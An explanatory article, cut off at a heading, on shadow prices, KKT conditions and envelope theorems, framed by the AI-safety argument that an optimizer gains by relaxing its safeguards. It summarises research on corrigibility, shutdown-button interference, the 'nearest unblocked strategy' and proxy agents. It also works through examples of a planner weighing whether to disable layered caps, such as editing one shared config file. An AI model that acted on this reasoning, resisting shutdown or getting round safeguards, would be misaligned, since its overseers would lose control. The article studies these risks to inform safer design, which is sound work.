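# Shadow prices and an optimizer's incentive to relax its restrictions

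## The argument that planners gain by getting round their safeguards

An optimizer is a person, firm or program that scores its options and picks the one with the highest score. Nearly every optimizer works under limits: a household has a budget, a factory has a fixed number of machines, and an AI system has the permissions its operators gave it. Economists and mathematicians measure the effect of such a limit with a shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable score rises when the limit is loosened very slightly. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, similarly argue that a capable planning system stands to gain by getting round a limit that keeps it from higher-scoring plans.

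A traveller is packing for a flight with a luggage limit of 20 kilograms. The traveller's objective, the quantity by which an optimizer ranks its options, is the usefulness of what goes into the suitcase. The weight limit is a restriction, meaning anything that removes options from an optimizer. A restriction written mathematically is a constraint. The options that the restrictions leave open make up the feasible set, which here is every selection of belongings that weighs 20 kilograms or less. The limit is slack if the traveller's best selection weighs 14 kilograms, and active if it weighs exactly 20. A restriction is binding if removing it would raise the best attainable score. An active limit is usually binding, but not if the suitcase happens to reach 20 kilograms with everything worth taking already inside. This exception is the reason to keep the two words apart, though many textbooks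 use "binding" for any active limit.

Suppose a program plans delivery rounds for a fleet of vans. Its score rises as the total distance falls, and its operators cap its computing time at ten minutes a night. The best plan it can find in that time covers 940 kilometres, but with unlimited time it would find one that covers 900. The cap's removal value is the total rise in the best attainable score from removing it, which here is the 40 kilometres saved. If the operators set the cap to keep the program from running for long without supervision, the cap is also a safeguard, meaning a restriction that people place on an AI system to keep it safe.

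### The five premises

The argument about safeguards runs as follows.

1. The safeguard rules out plans that score higher than any plan it leaves open.
2. Removing the safeguard therefore has a positive value, measured by the system's own objective.
3. Some action open to the system changes the safeguard.
4. That action costs less than it gains.
5. The system judges such actions by the same objective as all its other plans.

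The conclusion is that a planner which searches thoroughly enough will find the action and choose to relax the safeguard.

The premises do not include hostility or a wish for freedom. The argument holds even if the routing program does not resent the cap, just as the traveller need not resent the airline. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a restatement that treats human override as a hindrance to an agent whatever its goal, says explicitly that the argument does not require the agent to dislike people.

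Several authors developed this argument between 2008 and 2025, starting with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), addressed safeguards more directly. He imagined designers who try to stop a system from rewriting its own code by putting operating-system barriers around it. If rewriting the code serves the system's goals, Omohundro said, it "will treat any barriers as problems to solve".

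The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These intermediate goals include staying in operation and keeping one's present goals. Bostrom developed the thesis at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* observes that in the book he is humble about what a superintelligence would want but much less humble about the means it would use.

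Bostrom's standard categories don't include removing safeguards, but his thesis covers a safeguard that gets in the way of one of them. For example, a shutdown switch threatens continued operation, and a cap on computing time limits resources. The word "thoroughly" in the conclusion also comes from Bostrom. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to notice its instrumental reasons. He objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and he points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in tax returns, though they have good instrumental reasons to do it.

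Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) applied the argument to human correction in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it or switch it off, and they hold that an agent built to maximize almost any score has a default incentive to resist, since it can usually score more by carrying on. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the point for a wider public in the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces parts of those resources. They write that solving hard problems means getting around obstacles, and that a programmer's guardrail is another obstacle whenever it makes an objective harder to reach. In their view, finding a clever technical solution and getting past a safeguard take the same type of thinking, so developers can hardly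 train for one without getting the other. This claim about how capable minds work is much stronger than any of the five premises, which require only a planner that considers the relevant action.

### Three responses to a restriction

"Getting round" a safeguard covers two quite different things, and both differ from obeying it.

An optimizer may respond to a limit by staying within it. A traveller with a 20-kilogram limit packs 20 kilograms and leaves the rest at home, and a routing program with a ten-minute limit returns the best plan it has found by then. People who set limits expect this response. Textbook optimization problems also build it in, because they include no action that changes the limit.

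The optimizer may instead find a substitute that the wording of the restriction doesn't cover. The traveller wears the heavy coat and fills its pockets with books, because the airline weighs only the case. The routing program hands half of its search to a second machine whose running time nobody counts. This response is usually called the "nearest unblocked strategy", which is also the title of an article about it on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. If a system ranks plan X highest and its programmers add a penalty that covers X, the system may next choose the plan most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

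Arbital illustrates the pattern with a system whose objective is human happiness. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering heroin, so it considers cocaine instead. After they penalize the listed drugs, it considers researching a new one. When they penalize all forcible drugging by the AI, it considers building a separate machine to drug people, then paying humans to do it, and then running an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After each patch, the system seems harmless for a while, until it becomes more capable and finds new options. In the last round, it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

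The system in this story never alters a penalty. It takes every rule as written and chooses the best of what remains.

Arbital expects this pattern when three conditions hold. First, the system must select plans by their consequences or by some similar search, so that whatever led it to a banned plan also leads it to similar ones. Second, the domain must be too rich for the programmers to list those similar plans. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square does the same job. Physical hardware is harder to survey. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, and one design used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Third, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value in the domain. A chess program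 does not need endless patches against bad moves, because its designers can say precisely which final positions count as a win. Arbital also points to people who respond to a new law by adopting the closest practice that still satisfies its letter, and it recommends listing what a system may do rather than what it may not.

Soares and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the obvious remedy, a penalty for deceiving or manipulating the programmers. Under the penalty, the agent still has a reason to influence them, so it has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think that running such a search is already a design error, even if the programmers expect the search to fail.

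In the third response, the optimizer changes the restriction itself. The traveller pays the airline for another five kilograms, and the routing program edits the file that sets its cap at ten. An action like this is a lever. Using a lever isn't necessarily sabotage, since a program that asks its operator for a longer run and gets it has also changed the cap.

Shadow prices apply to this third response because they measure what the optimizer gains when the limit moves. A substitute doesn't require the limit to move, since it already lies in the feasible set as the rule defines it, and the optimizer chooses it by comparing it with the other permitted plans. But the availability of a substitute affects how much the optimizer gains from moving the limit. Suppose that the second machine lets the routing program reach a plan of 905 kilometres with the cap in place. Lifting the cap would then save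 5 kilometres instead of 40. An optimizer that can get round a safeguard may therefore have little reason to remove it, and closing the loophole restores that reason. Omohundro's talk shows how easily the two responses can be confused. After its designers give it an aversion to changing its own code, his system builds proxy agents to run the altered computations, which gets round the restriction without changing it.

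### Which premises the mathematics supports

Removing the safeguard leaves every plan it allowed still available, so the best score without it, V′, cannot be lower than the best score with it, V. V′ is strictly higher exactly when some plan that the safeguard excludes beats every plan it allows, which is premise 1. Premise 2 therefore follows from premise 1, and the removal value is V′ − V. This holds for a traveller, a firm or a program, provided there is a best plan both with and without the safeguard.

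Whether premise 1 is true of a given safeguard is an empirical question, but there is reason to expect it of any safeguard that affects what the optimizer chooses. If removing the safeguard would change the optimizer's choice, the new choice must be a plan that the safeguard had excluded, and the optimizer must rank it above the old one unless the two tie. So if premise 1 is false of a safeguard, the optimizer would mostly have respected that safeguard anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that developers need safeguards precisely in the cases where an AI is not fully aligned, and that the AI has an incentive to subvert them in those cases.

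The size of V′ − V does not determine whether any of premises 3 to 5 is true. The removal value of the cap is 40 kilometres whether or not the program can write to the configuration file, and even if the program has no representation of the file.

Soares and colleagues show in a small model what the remaining premises contribute. An agent acts once, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent collects its ordinary score. If somebody does, it collects a fixed score c for shutting down. The agent can also interfere at the first step, for instance by deceiving the programmers, which lowers its ordinary score by an amount χ and makes a press less likely. Let p be the probability that the button stays unpressed when the agent does not interfere, δ the amount by which interference raises that probability, and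 v the ordinary score that an interfering agent still reaches. Interference pays when

δ(v − c) > pχ.

The left side is the increase in the chance of carrying on, multiplied by how much more carrying on is worth than shutting down. The right side is the expected penalty for interfering. Suppose the ordinary score is 100, the penalty is 5 (so v is 95), the shutdown score is 20, and interfering raises the chance of no press from 0.5 to 0.9. The left side is then 30 and the right side is 2.5. The agent expects a score of 60 if it leaves the button alone and 87.5 if it interferes. It would stop interfering only if the shutdown score rose to at least 88.75.

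Their first theorem is that such a threshold always exists. It concerns premise 4 and assumes premises 3 and 5. The model gives the agent an action that interferes with the button (premise 3) and defines the agent as a maximizer of one expected score over everything it does (premise 5). A real system might lack that action, or might lose enough from being detected to reverse the inequality.

The range of goals to which the conclusion applies is also disputed. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards particular choices without guaranteeing them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but also proves that neither power nor any other such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Knowing that an agent has an instrumental reason to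 seek power therefore often does not help to predict what it will do. Both results weaken the general claim that almost any goal leads to resistance. They count less against the five premises when these are applied to one known objective and one known safeguard, where V′ − V is a definite number.

Premise 5 is the most open to criticism. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on the Arbital article that a design of the form "maximize this, except by these bad methods" looks so plainly doomed that people are unlikely to build it, and that other researchers may doubt that sophisticated AI systems will pursue explicitly represented goals at all. Joe Carlsmith's reply to the 2025 book, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, goes further. It separates how much an AI wants the power that rogue behaviour would bring from how averse it is to the rogue action itself,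 and from how much it fears failing. An AI could stand to gain a great deal by disabling a safeguard and still refuse because it is averse to the act itself, much as an honest person does not weigh the gains from each possible theft. The safeguard's removal value would then be large, but premise 5 would be false.

Carlsmith thinks safety will have to rest largely on motivations of this sort, but he does not claim they are secure. He concedes that an AI that also cares about some long-term outcome might look for the nearest unblocked strategy that its scruples happen to permit.

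## What a shadow price measures

The removal value V′ − V is the value of removing a safeguard entirely. A numerical limit can also be relaxed slightly, for example by adding a few seconds to a ten-minute computing cap, and a shadow price applies to these much smaller changes.

Suppose a program can run for x hours a night and scores f(x) = 20x − x² points. The early hours add a lot to the score and later ones add less. Past ten hours the score falls, perhaps because the running costs outweigh any better plan. The program's operators cap its running time at 4 hours. Problems of this type have the general form

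maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b,

where g(x) is the amount of the limited quantity that option x uses and b is the limit. Here g(x) = x and b = 4. The score is still rising at 4 hours, so the program uses the whole allowance and scores 80 − 16 = 64. Without the cap it would run for 10 hours and score 100, so the removal value is 36.

Let v(b) be the best attainable score when the cap is b hours. For any cap up to 10 hours, v(b) = 20b − b². Raising the cap from 4 hours to 5 increases the best score from 64 to 75, a gain of 11 points. Raising it from 4 hours by a tenth of an hour gains 1.19 points, or 11.9 per hour, and raising it by a hundredth gains 0.1199, or 11.99 per hour. As the step shrinks, the rate approaches 12 points per hour. This limit is the derivative of v at b = 4, and it is the cap's shadow price, λ.

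### The Lagrangian and the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

In most problems nobody can write v(b) down as a formula. The usual method finds λ and the best option together, by replacing the limit with a price. It uses a function called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = f(x) − λ(g(x) − b).

The optimizer may now use any amount of the limited quantity, but it loses λ points for each unit above b and gains λ points for each unit below, where λ is the limit's multiplier. The price λ is right when the optimizer's best choice meets the limit even though it is free to exceed it. In the example, a price of 5 points per hour is too low, because the program would score highest by running for 7.5 hours and losing points for the extra 3.5. At 12 points per hour, its best choice is exactly 4 hours, so it loses no points and scores 64.

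The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions state what must be true of the best option x and its multiplier λ. With one choice and one limit, there are four:

1. f′(x) = λg′(x). At the chosen option, a slightly larger x adds as much to the score as it costs at the price λ.
2. g(x) ≤ b. The option respects the limit.
3. λ ≥ 0. The price is never negative.
4. λ(g(x) − b) = 0. Either the price is zero or the option exactly reaches the limit.

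The fourth condition, complementary slackness, means that a slack limit has a price of zero. The optimizer already has some of the limited resource to spare, so a little more adds nothing.

In *Optimization with inequality constraints*, the economist Osborne explains the third condition by supposing that λ is negative. Tightening the limit slightly would then raise the best score, which is impossible because a tighter limit can only remove options. Osborne names the conditions after Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who presented their results in 1950, and notes that William Karush had established such results in 1939.

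The fourth condition requires λ = 0 or x = 4. If λ = 0, the first condition becomes 20 − 2x = 0, so x = 10, which exceeds the cap. If x = 4, the first condition gives λ = 20 − 8 = 12, and the other conditions hold. The only solution is therefore x = 4 with λ = 12.

The method needs some assumptions, because a best option can exist without any multiplier. Osborne gives the example of maximizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is permitted, so it is the best option, but the first condition then becomes 1 = 0 for every λ. If the limit were x² ≤ b, the best score would be √b, whose slope grows without bound as b approaches zero, so no finite shadow price can describe the first small loosening. Slater's condition excludes this case by requiring that g be convex (its graph curves upwards or runs straight) and that some option keep g strictly below the limit.

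An option can also satisfy all four conditions without being the best. Osborne proves that this cannot happen if f is concave (its graph curves downwards or runs straight) and g is convex. The running example meets both requirements. From here on, a "concave problem" means one that meets them.

### Why the multiplier equals the shadow price

λ first enters the Lagrangian as a price that keeps the optimizer within the limit. It also equals the derivative of v, and the online tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* gives a short proof of this for two choice variables.

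Let x\*(b) be the best option when the limit is b, so that v(b) = f(x\*(b)). By the chain rule,

v′(b) = f′(x\*) · x\*′(b).

The first Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition lets us replace f′(x\*) with λg′(x\*), which gives

v′(b) = λ · g′(x\*) · x\*′(b).

While the limit is active, g(x\*(b)) = b. Differentiating both sides gives g′(x\*) · x\*′(b) = 1, and so v′(b) = λ.

This is a case of the envelope theorem, which describes how the best attainable value responds to a change in a parameter of the problem. The rate of change is the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to that parameter, with the choice held fixed at its best value. The limit b appears in the Lagrangian only in the term +λb, so the rate is λ. The optimizer will also adjust its choice when b changes, but L is flat in x near the optimum, so a small adjustment adds almost nothing. If the cap rises from 4 hours to 4.1, the fixed-choice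 calculation gives a gain of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 points, while the true gain is 1.19. The error of 0.01 is the square of the step, so it shrinks much faster than the step does.

Border's *Classical Envelope Theorem* writes out every term of the derivative for problems with several choices and constraints. The terms from the changing choice cancel because of the first condition, and those from the changing multiplier vanish because the chosen option exactly satisfies each constraint. Border also explains the theorem's name. An envelope is a curve that touches one member of a family of curves at each of its points. In the running example, every price λ gives a straight line showing the best value of the Lagrangian for each cap. The line for λ = 12 is 16 + 12b, and the line for λ = 2 is 81 + 2b. The curve v(b) runs beneath these lines and touches the first at b = 4 and the second at b = 9.

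### Marginal value and total value

A shadow price is a marginal value, the value of the next small unit. The general argument about safeguards uses a total value, V′ − V. Multiplying the shadow price by the size of the change can give a poor estimate of that total. Without its cap, the program would use 6 more hours. The estimate is then 12 × 6 = 72, twice the actual value of removing the cap, which is 36.

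The estimate is too high because λ falls as the cap rises. For any cap up to 10 hours, λ = 20 − 2b.

| Cap b (hours) | Best run (hours) | Best score v(b) | Shadow price λ | Removal value | λ × hours still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| 6 | 6 | 84 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 9 | 9 | 99 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each small increase in b is worth the shadow price λ at that point times the size of the increase, so the removal value is the area under the graph of λ against b from 4 hours to 10. This area is a triangle 6 hours wide and 12 points per hour high, which gives 36 points. The linear estimate uses the area of the whole rectangle around the triangle, which gives 72 points. The estimate is exactly twice the removal value because λ falls in a straight line here, and another score function could give a different ratio.

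At a cap of 10 hours, the program still uses every permitted hour, but λ is zero. The cap is active but not binding, like the limit on the full suitcase. Osborne points out that the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions allow an active constraint to have a multiplier of zero.

In a concave problem, loosening a cap never gains more than λ per unit. The option halfway between the best options under any two caps uses no more than the average of the caps and scores at least the average of the two best scores. With caps of 0 and 8 hours, for example, the best scores are 0 and 96, which average 48, while a cap of 4 hours allows 64. The graph of v therefore curves downwards or runs straight, so each further unit of loosening gains no more than the one before it.

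The lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, prove the same bound directly from the Lagrangian. They treat problems of minimizing a cost, so the signs change for a score. If λ is the multiplier at the limit b, then for every other limit c,

v(c) ≤ v(b) + λ(c − b).

The proof has three steps. Any option permitted under the limit c has g(x) ≤ c, so adding −λ(g(x) − c) to its score cannot lower it. This adjusted score equals the Lagrangian for the original limit plus λ(c − b). In a concave problem that meets Slater's condition, strong duality holds, so the Lagrangian's highest value at the shadow price λ is v(b).

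The inequality also applies to tightening. An optimizer gains at most λ for each unit of loosening and loses at least λ for each unit of tightening. For example, cutting the cap from 4 hours to 3 lowers the best score from 64 to 51, a loss of 13.

For a safeguard on a concave problem, a low shadow price is therefore more informative than a high one. If λ = 2 at a cap of 9 hours, another hour adds at most 2 points to the score. If λ = 12, removing the cap might still add little, because the score could level off just past 9 hours. A positive derivative of v means that some looser limit gives a better score, so the restriction is binding and premise 2 holds. If λ is zero, the inequality shows that no looser limit would help.

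None of this necessarily holds for problems that aren't concave. Osborne considers maximizing xy when x and y cannot be negative and their sum cannot exceed 6. The best score is 9, and the shadow price λ is 3. Raising the limit to 8 would raise the best score to 16, a gain of 7, whereas multiplying the shadow price by the increase in the limit gives a predicted gain of 6.

### Prices in a linear programme

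In a linear programme, where the objective and all the limits are straight-line functions of the choices, multipliers can be read almost literally as prices.

Suppose a workshop has 40 hours of labour and 30 kilograms of timber. A chair takes 1 hour and 1 kilogram and earns £5, and a table takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram and earns £8. The workshop earns the most, £180, by making 20 chairs and 10 tables, which uses up both resources.

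Suppose a buyer wants the whole stock of labour and timber as cheaply as possible. The workshop will sell only if the labour and timber for each product fetch at least what the product would earn. The buyer's cheapest acceptable offer is £3 an hour for labour and £2 a kilogram for timber. At those prices, the labour and timber for a chair fetch £5 and those for a table fetch £8. The buyer pays £120 for labour and £60 for timber, a total of £180.

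The buyer's problem is the dual of the workshop's, and its unknown prices are the dual variables. The two totals agree because of strong duality, the theorem that if a linear programme has an optimal solution, then so does its dual, and the two optimal values are equal (Stanford lecture *Duality*, 2025). The buyer's prices are also the workshop's shadow prices. With one more hour of labour, the workshop could make 19 chairs and 11 tables and earn £183. With one more kilogram of timber instead, it could make 22 chairs and 9 tables and earn £182.

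Complementary slackness gives a rule for each problem. Suppose the workshop also has 50 litres of varnish and each piece of furniture takes one litre. It has 20 litres left over, so the price of varnish is zero. The workshop would not make a stool that takes 1 hour and 2 kilograms and sells for £6, because those inputs are worth £7 in other uses. According to the lecture, a production plan and a set of prices that each satisfy their own limits are both optimal if and only if both rules hold.

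Shadow prices in a linear programme change in jumps, whereas the shadow price in the running example declines smoothly. The lecture's example maximizes Y subject to Y ≤ 2X, Y ≤ X + 1, X ≤ 2 and an adjustable cap, X ≤ a. The shadow price of the cap is 2 when a is between 0 and 1, and 1 when a is between 1 and 2. Above 2 it is 0, because X ≤ 2 is then the binding limit. Within each range the linear estimate is exact, so raising the cap from 0.2 to 0.8 increases Y by 1.2. At a = 1 there is no single rate, because loosening the cap increases Y by 1 per unit and tightening it reduces Y by 2 per unit.

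### The units of a shadow price

The workshop's shadow prices are £3 per hour for labour and £2 per kilogram for timber. Because the units differ, the larger number doesn't mean that labour is the more pressing shortage. If labour were measured in minutes, its shadow price would be £0.05 per minute, but the shortage would be the same.

A shadow price always has units of score per unit of limit. *Optimization with an equality constraint* illustrates this with a bribery example. A law requires a firm to use equal amounts of two inputs, but the firm would earn more by using extra of the second. A government inspector offers to overlook a small excess, ε, in return for a bribe. The firm would pay at most the extra profit, which is about λε, where λ is the shadow price. With both inputs priced at 1 and the tutorial's figures for the firm's technology, λ is one third, so the bribe can be at most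 about a third of a unit of money per unit of excess.

The multipliers of two safeguards are not comparable without knowing how many points the program must give up to relax each one. Suppose that the program with the 4-hour cap may also change only 50 files a night without human review, and that this second limit has a shadow price of 0.5 points per file, compared with 12 points per hour for the cap. If the program must give up 15 points to obtain another hour but only 0.1 points to obtain another file, it loses points overall by relaxing the cap and gains points by relaxing the file limit. Premise 4 of the argument about safeguards concerns this comparison between the points gained and the points given up, and λ measures only the gain.

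Rewriting a limit in an equivalent form can also change its multiplier. The cap x ≤ 4 permits the same running times as x² ≤ 16, because the program cannot run for a negative time. In the second form, the first Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition at x = 4 becomes 12 = 8λ, so λ is 1.5 points per squared hour. The removal value is still 36 points, because the safeguard is the same. Removal values are therefore easier to compare across safeguards, provided that the objective is the same. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply both λ and the removal value by ten without changing any choice.

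### Arbitrary choice sets

The proof that v′(b) = λ assumed that the best option changes smoothly with the limit. In many real choices it doesn't, because the optimizer picks from a list of separate plans. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the envelope formula holds under much weaker assumptions.

Let an optimizer choose x from any set at all to maximize a score f(x, t) that depends on a parameter t, and let V(t) be the best score. If x\* is a best option at t, the formula is

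V′(t) = the derivative of f(x\*, t) with respect to t, with x\* held fixed.

The formula requires that the chosen option's score be differentiable in t and that V be differentiable at t. The choice set need not be convex, and its members need not be numbers.

Osborne gives a version of the following short proof in *The envelope theorem*. If we keep the option x\* that is best at t while the parameter moves to another value s, its score f(x\*, s) can equal the best score V(s) but never exceed it. The gap V(s) − f(x\*, s) is therefore never negative, and it is zero at s = t. Since the gap is smallest at t, its slope there is zero, so V and f(x\*, ·) have the same slope at t.

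Suppose the program can run only for 0, 2, 5 or 10 hours, which score 0, 36, 75 and 100 points, and that the operators charge it t points per hour instead of capping its time. At a charge of 8, the best run is 5 hours, for a net score of 35. The formula correctly gives V a slope of −5, so a small rise in the charge lowers the net score by 5 times that rise. At a charge of exactly 5, the 5-hour and 10-hour runs tie at 50 points. V has a slope of −10 just below that charge and −5 just above it, so it has no derivative there and the formula doesn't apply. The same happens at charges of 13 and 18. The formula holds at every other positive charge.

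Unlike a charge, which changes the scores of the options, a cap changes which options are available. Milgrom and Segal extend their results to convex programming and to problems whose constraints depend on a parameter. The standard approach for a cap uses the Lagrangian, in which b is part of the score. Recovering λ as the derivative of v this way again requires the problem to be concave and to satisfy Slater's condition. *A nonsmooth approach to envelope theorems*, by Morand, Reffett and Tarafdar, also covers nonconvex problems with inequality constraints, but it relies on a stricter condition on the constraints.

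So the freedom to use any choice set only partly extends to shadow prices. In *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*, Sah and Zhao (1990) had already warned that the standard theorem requires every choice variable to be continuous, which excludes yes-or-no decisions and whole numbers of projects. The program has only four possible runs, so a 4-hour cap has a shadow price of zero because a few more minutes would not make another of those runs possible, but removing the cap would raise the best score from 36 to 100.

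## Whether every binding restriction is worth removing

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 because enlarging the feasible set never lowers the best score that a single optimizer with a fixed objective can reach. Every option the optimizer had before is still available, so V′, the best score without a restriction, is at least V, the best score with it.

Removing a restriction raises the best score exactly when the restriction had excluded every option that scores V′. If it permitted even one of them, V already equals V′ and removal adds nothing. For example, if two delivery plans tie for best at 900 kilometres and a safeguard forbids only one of them, the safeguard's removal value is zero.

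The proof makes several assumptions, though it does not require smooth curves or numerical choices. Each option must score the same with and without the restriction, and the act of removing it must not reduce the score. The objective must be fixed and known, because a restriction can otherwise be worth keeping for the information it provides. The optimizer must also find the best option in any set it is given. A program that samples plans at random for ten minutes may do worse with a longer list, because good plans may make up a smaller share of it. Finally, a best option must exist both with and without the restriction. If a rule requires the program in the running example to run for less than 10 hours, its score can get arbitrarily close to 100 points, but no run is best. Removing the rule would allow the only run that scores 100, but the gain would be smaller than any positive amount.

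"Every binding restriction has a positive removal value" is true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether any particular safeguard binds. A ban on sending email, for example, binds only if some plan that sends email beats every plan that doesn't. In textbooks that call any active limit "binding", the statement is false.

### Limits whose multipliers mislead

Checking whether the optimizer uses its whole allowance can give the wrong answer about whether a limit binds, and so can checking the multiplier. Both tests can fail even in simple variants of the running example, in which a program that runs for x hours scores 20x − x² points and does best at 10 hours.

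| Restriction | Best permitted score | Multiplier or marginal value, per hour | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 hours | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate caps of 4 hours | 64 | 12, split in any way | 0 for either cap, 36 for both |
| Cap of 5 hours, with runs of 0, 4 or 8 hours only | 64 | 0 | 32 |
| Exactly 12 hours | 96 | −4 | 4 |

The 10-hour cap is active but not binding, even if logs show the program using its full allowance every night. McCarl and Spreen (2020) likewise note in *Duality in Linear Programming* that a fully used resource can have a price of zero.

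This cap could start to bind even if nobody changes it. Suppose electricity becomes cheaper and the score changes to 24x − x². The best run is now 12 hours and scores 144, but the cap limits the program to 140, so the removal value rises from 0 to 4. Whether a safeguard binds depends on the system's objective and abilities as well as on the safeguard, so the answer may change from one version of a system to the next.

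### Redundant limits and layered safeguards

Suppose the scheduler and the operating system each stop the program after 4 hours. Removing only one cap gains nothing, because the other still stops the program at 4 hours, so neither cap is binding by itself. Removing both gains 36 points, so the two caps are binding as a pair.

With two limits, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions give each its own multiplier, and the slope of the score must equal their sum. The slope at 4 hours is 12, so λ₁ + λ₂ = 12. The pairs (12, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 12) all satisfy the conditions. A positive multiplier therefore does not prove that a limit binds if other valid multipliers exist.

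Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, interprets such a range by giving each limit two prices. The buying price is the rate at which the best score rises when the limit loosens, and the selling price is the rate at which it falls when the limit tightens. In a linear programme, the buying price is the smallest valid multiplier and the selling price is the largest. The running example isn't linear, but the rule still gives the right answer. Loosening one of the caps gains 0 points per hour, while tightening it loses 12 points per hour.

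Redundancy can be harder to spot when the limits look different. McCarl and Spreen maximize 3X + 2Y subject to X + Y ≤ 100, X ≤ 50 and Y ≤ 50. The best choice is 50 of each, which reaches all three limits and scores 250. The shadow prices of the three limits, in order, can be 0, 3 and 2, or 2, 1 and 0. Raising the limit on the total to 101 gains nothing, whereas lowering it to 99 lowers the score by 2. Removing either the limit on the total or the limit on Y leaves the solution unchanged, but removing both lets Y grow indefinitely, so the score has no maximum.

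Ho warns that when a problem has several valid sets of multipliers, ordinary software prints only one and doesn't indicate that others exist. In his test problem, a buyer must meet three requirements at the lowest cost. LINDO, a commercial package, gave the first requirement a multiplier of 0 and the third a multiplier of 13.5, while Ho's experimental program gave them 18 and 0. When Ho raised the first requirement by 0.1, the cost rose by 1.8, although LINDO's multiplier for that requirement was 0. Ranking a system's safeguards by one set of multipliers, to see which it would gain most from removing, could be equally arbitrary.

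For layered safeguards, the useful quantity is the removal value of each combination. Suppose a program incurs a 10-point penalty for each 4-hour cap it disables and gains 36 points once no cap remains. With two caps, disabling one loses 10 points because the other still applies, while disabling both yields a net gain of 36 − 20 = 16. A planner will therefore remove both caps if it considers the two changes together, but neither if it considers one change at a time. With four caps, the penalties total 40 points, so removing them all would lose 4 points overall. Extra layers therefore help even against a thorough planner, provided that each must be removed separately. If all four caps read their limit from the same file, one edit with a 10-point penalty removes them all, for a net gain of 26.

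When safeguards are layered, the value of removing one also depends on whether the others are working. If the scheduler's cap fails by accident, the value of removing the operating system's cap rises from 0 to 36. A test of the program with both caps working could therefore miss an incentive that appears when one of them breaks.

The gains from removing different rules can overlap. Suppose one rule forbids plan P and another forbids plan Q. Both plans score 100, and the best other plan scores 64. Removing either rule gains 36, but removing both also gains only 36. An optimizer would therefore remove whichever rule is easier to remove and leave the other in place.

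### Limits on separate options

If the program can run only for 0, 4 or 8 hours, a 5-hour cap leaves one hour unused and has a marginal value of zero. Removing the cap still raises the best score from 64 to 96, so the cap is binding even though it is slack. In a concave problem, removing a slack cap never raises the best score.

Many safeguards resemble this cap more than the smooth one. A program either has a password or doesn't, and either needs a person's approval to send a payment or doesn't. Such safeguards can't be loosened slightly, so shadow prices don't apply to them, but they still have removal values.

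Economists have tried to define useful prices for these problems. *A shadow price in integer programming for management decision* (Kim and Cho, 1988) uses average instead of marginal gains. In the example, a program with a cap of 5 hours needs 3 more to gain 32 points, an average of about 10.7 points per hour. The abstract of *Average shadow price in integer programming and its stability analysis* (1999) recommends this kind of price where marginal analysis gives no useful information. *The Marginal Unit Shadow Price* (Mukherjee and Chatterjee, 2003) considers limits that can move only in discrete steps and gives a condition under which the price of one step equals the average price. The two prices differ at the 5-hour cap, because a sixth hour alone gains nothing, but they agree at a cap of 7, because one more hour gains all 32 points.

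A positive price on a slack safeguard need not be a mistake, since an optimizer can have some of its allowance unused and still gain from a larger one. The usual rules, however, price a slack limit at zero. In *A Note on the Dual Prices of Integer Programs*, Klevorick and Alcaly (1966) treated it as a defect that an earlier pricing method, by Baumol and Gomory, put nonzero prices on free goods. They proposed a correction and conceded that it might not be entirely satisfactory.

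### Limits that fix an exact amount

Suppose the operators require the program to run for exactly 12 hours, so that a monitoring test covers a whole working day. The program scores 96 points, and the slope of the score at 12 hours is −4, so the multiplier is −4. Dropping the requirement lets the program stop at 10 hours and gain 4 points, so the negative multiplier is consistent with the rule that removing a restriction never lowers the best score.

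The multiplier describes a different change, such as raising the requirement from 12 hours to 13. This replaces the single option of 12 hours with the single option of 13, so the feasible set doesn't grow and the best score can move either way. Here it falls to 91. McCarl and Spreen give the same reason for allowing the multiplier of an equality to take either sign. They also show that an equality is equivalent to a pair of inequalities. In this case, "at most 12 hours" has no effect on the best score, and "at least 12 hours" accounts for the whole removal value of 4.

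The number 4 appears in both the multiplier and the removal value by coincidence. The multiplier is in points per hour, and the removal value is in points. With a requirement of exactly 13 hours, the multiplier would be −6 and the removal value 9.

### Limits that also apply to a rival

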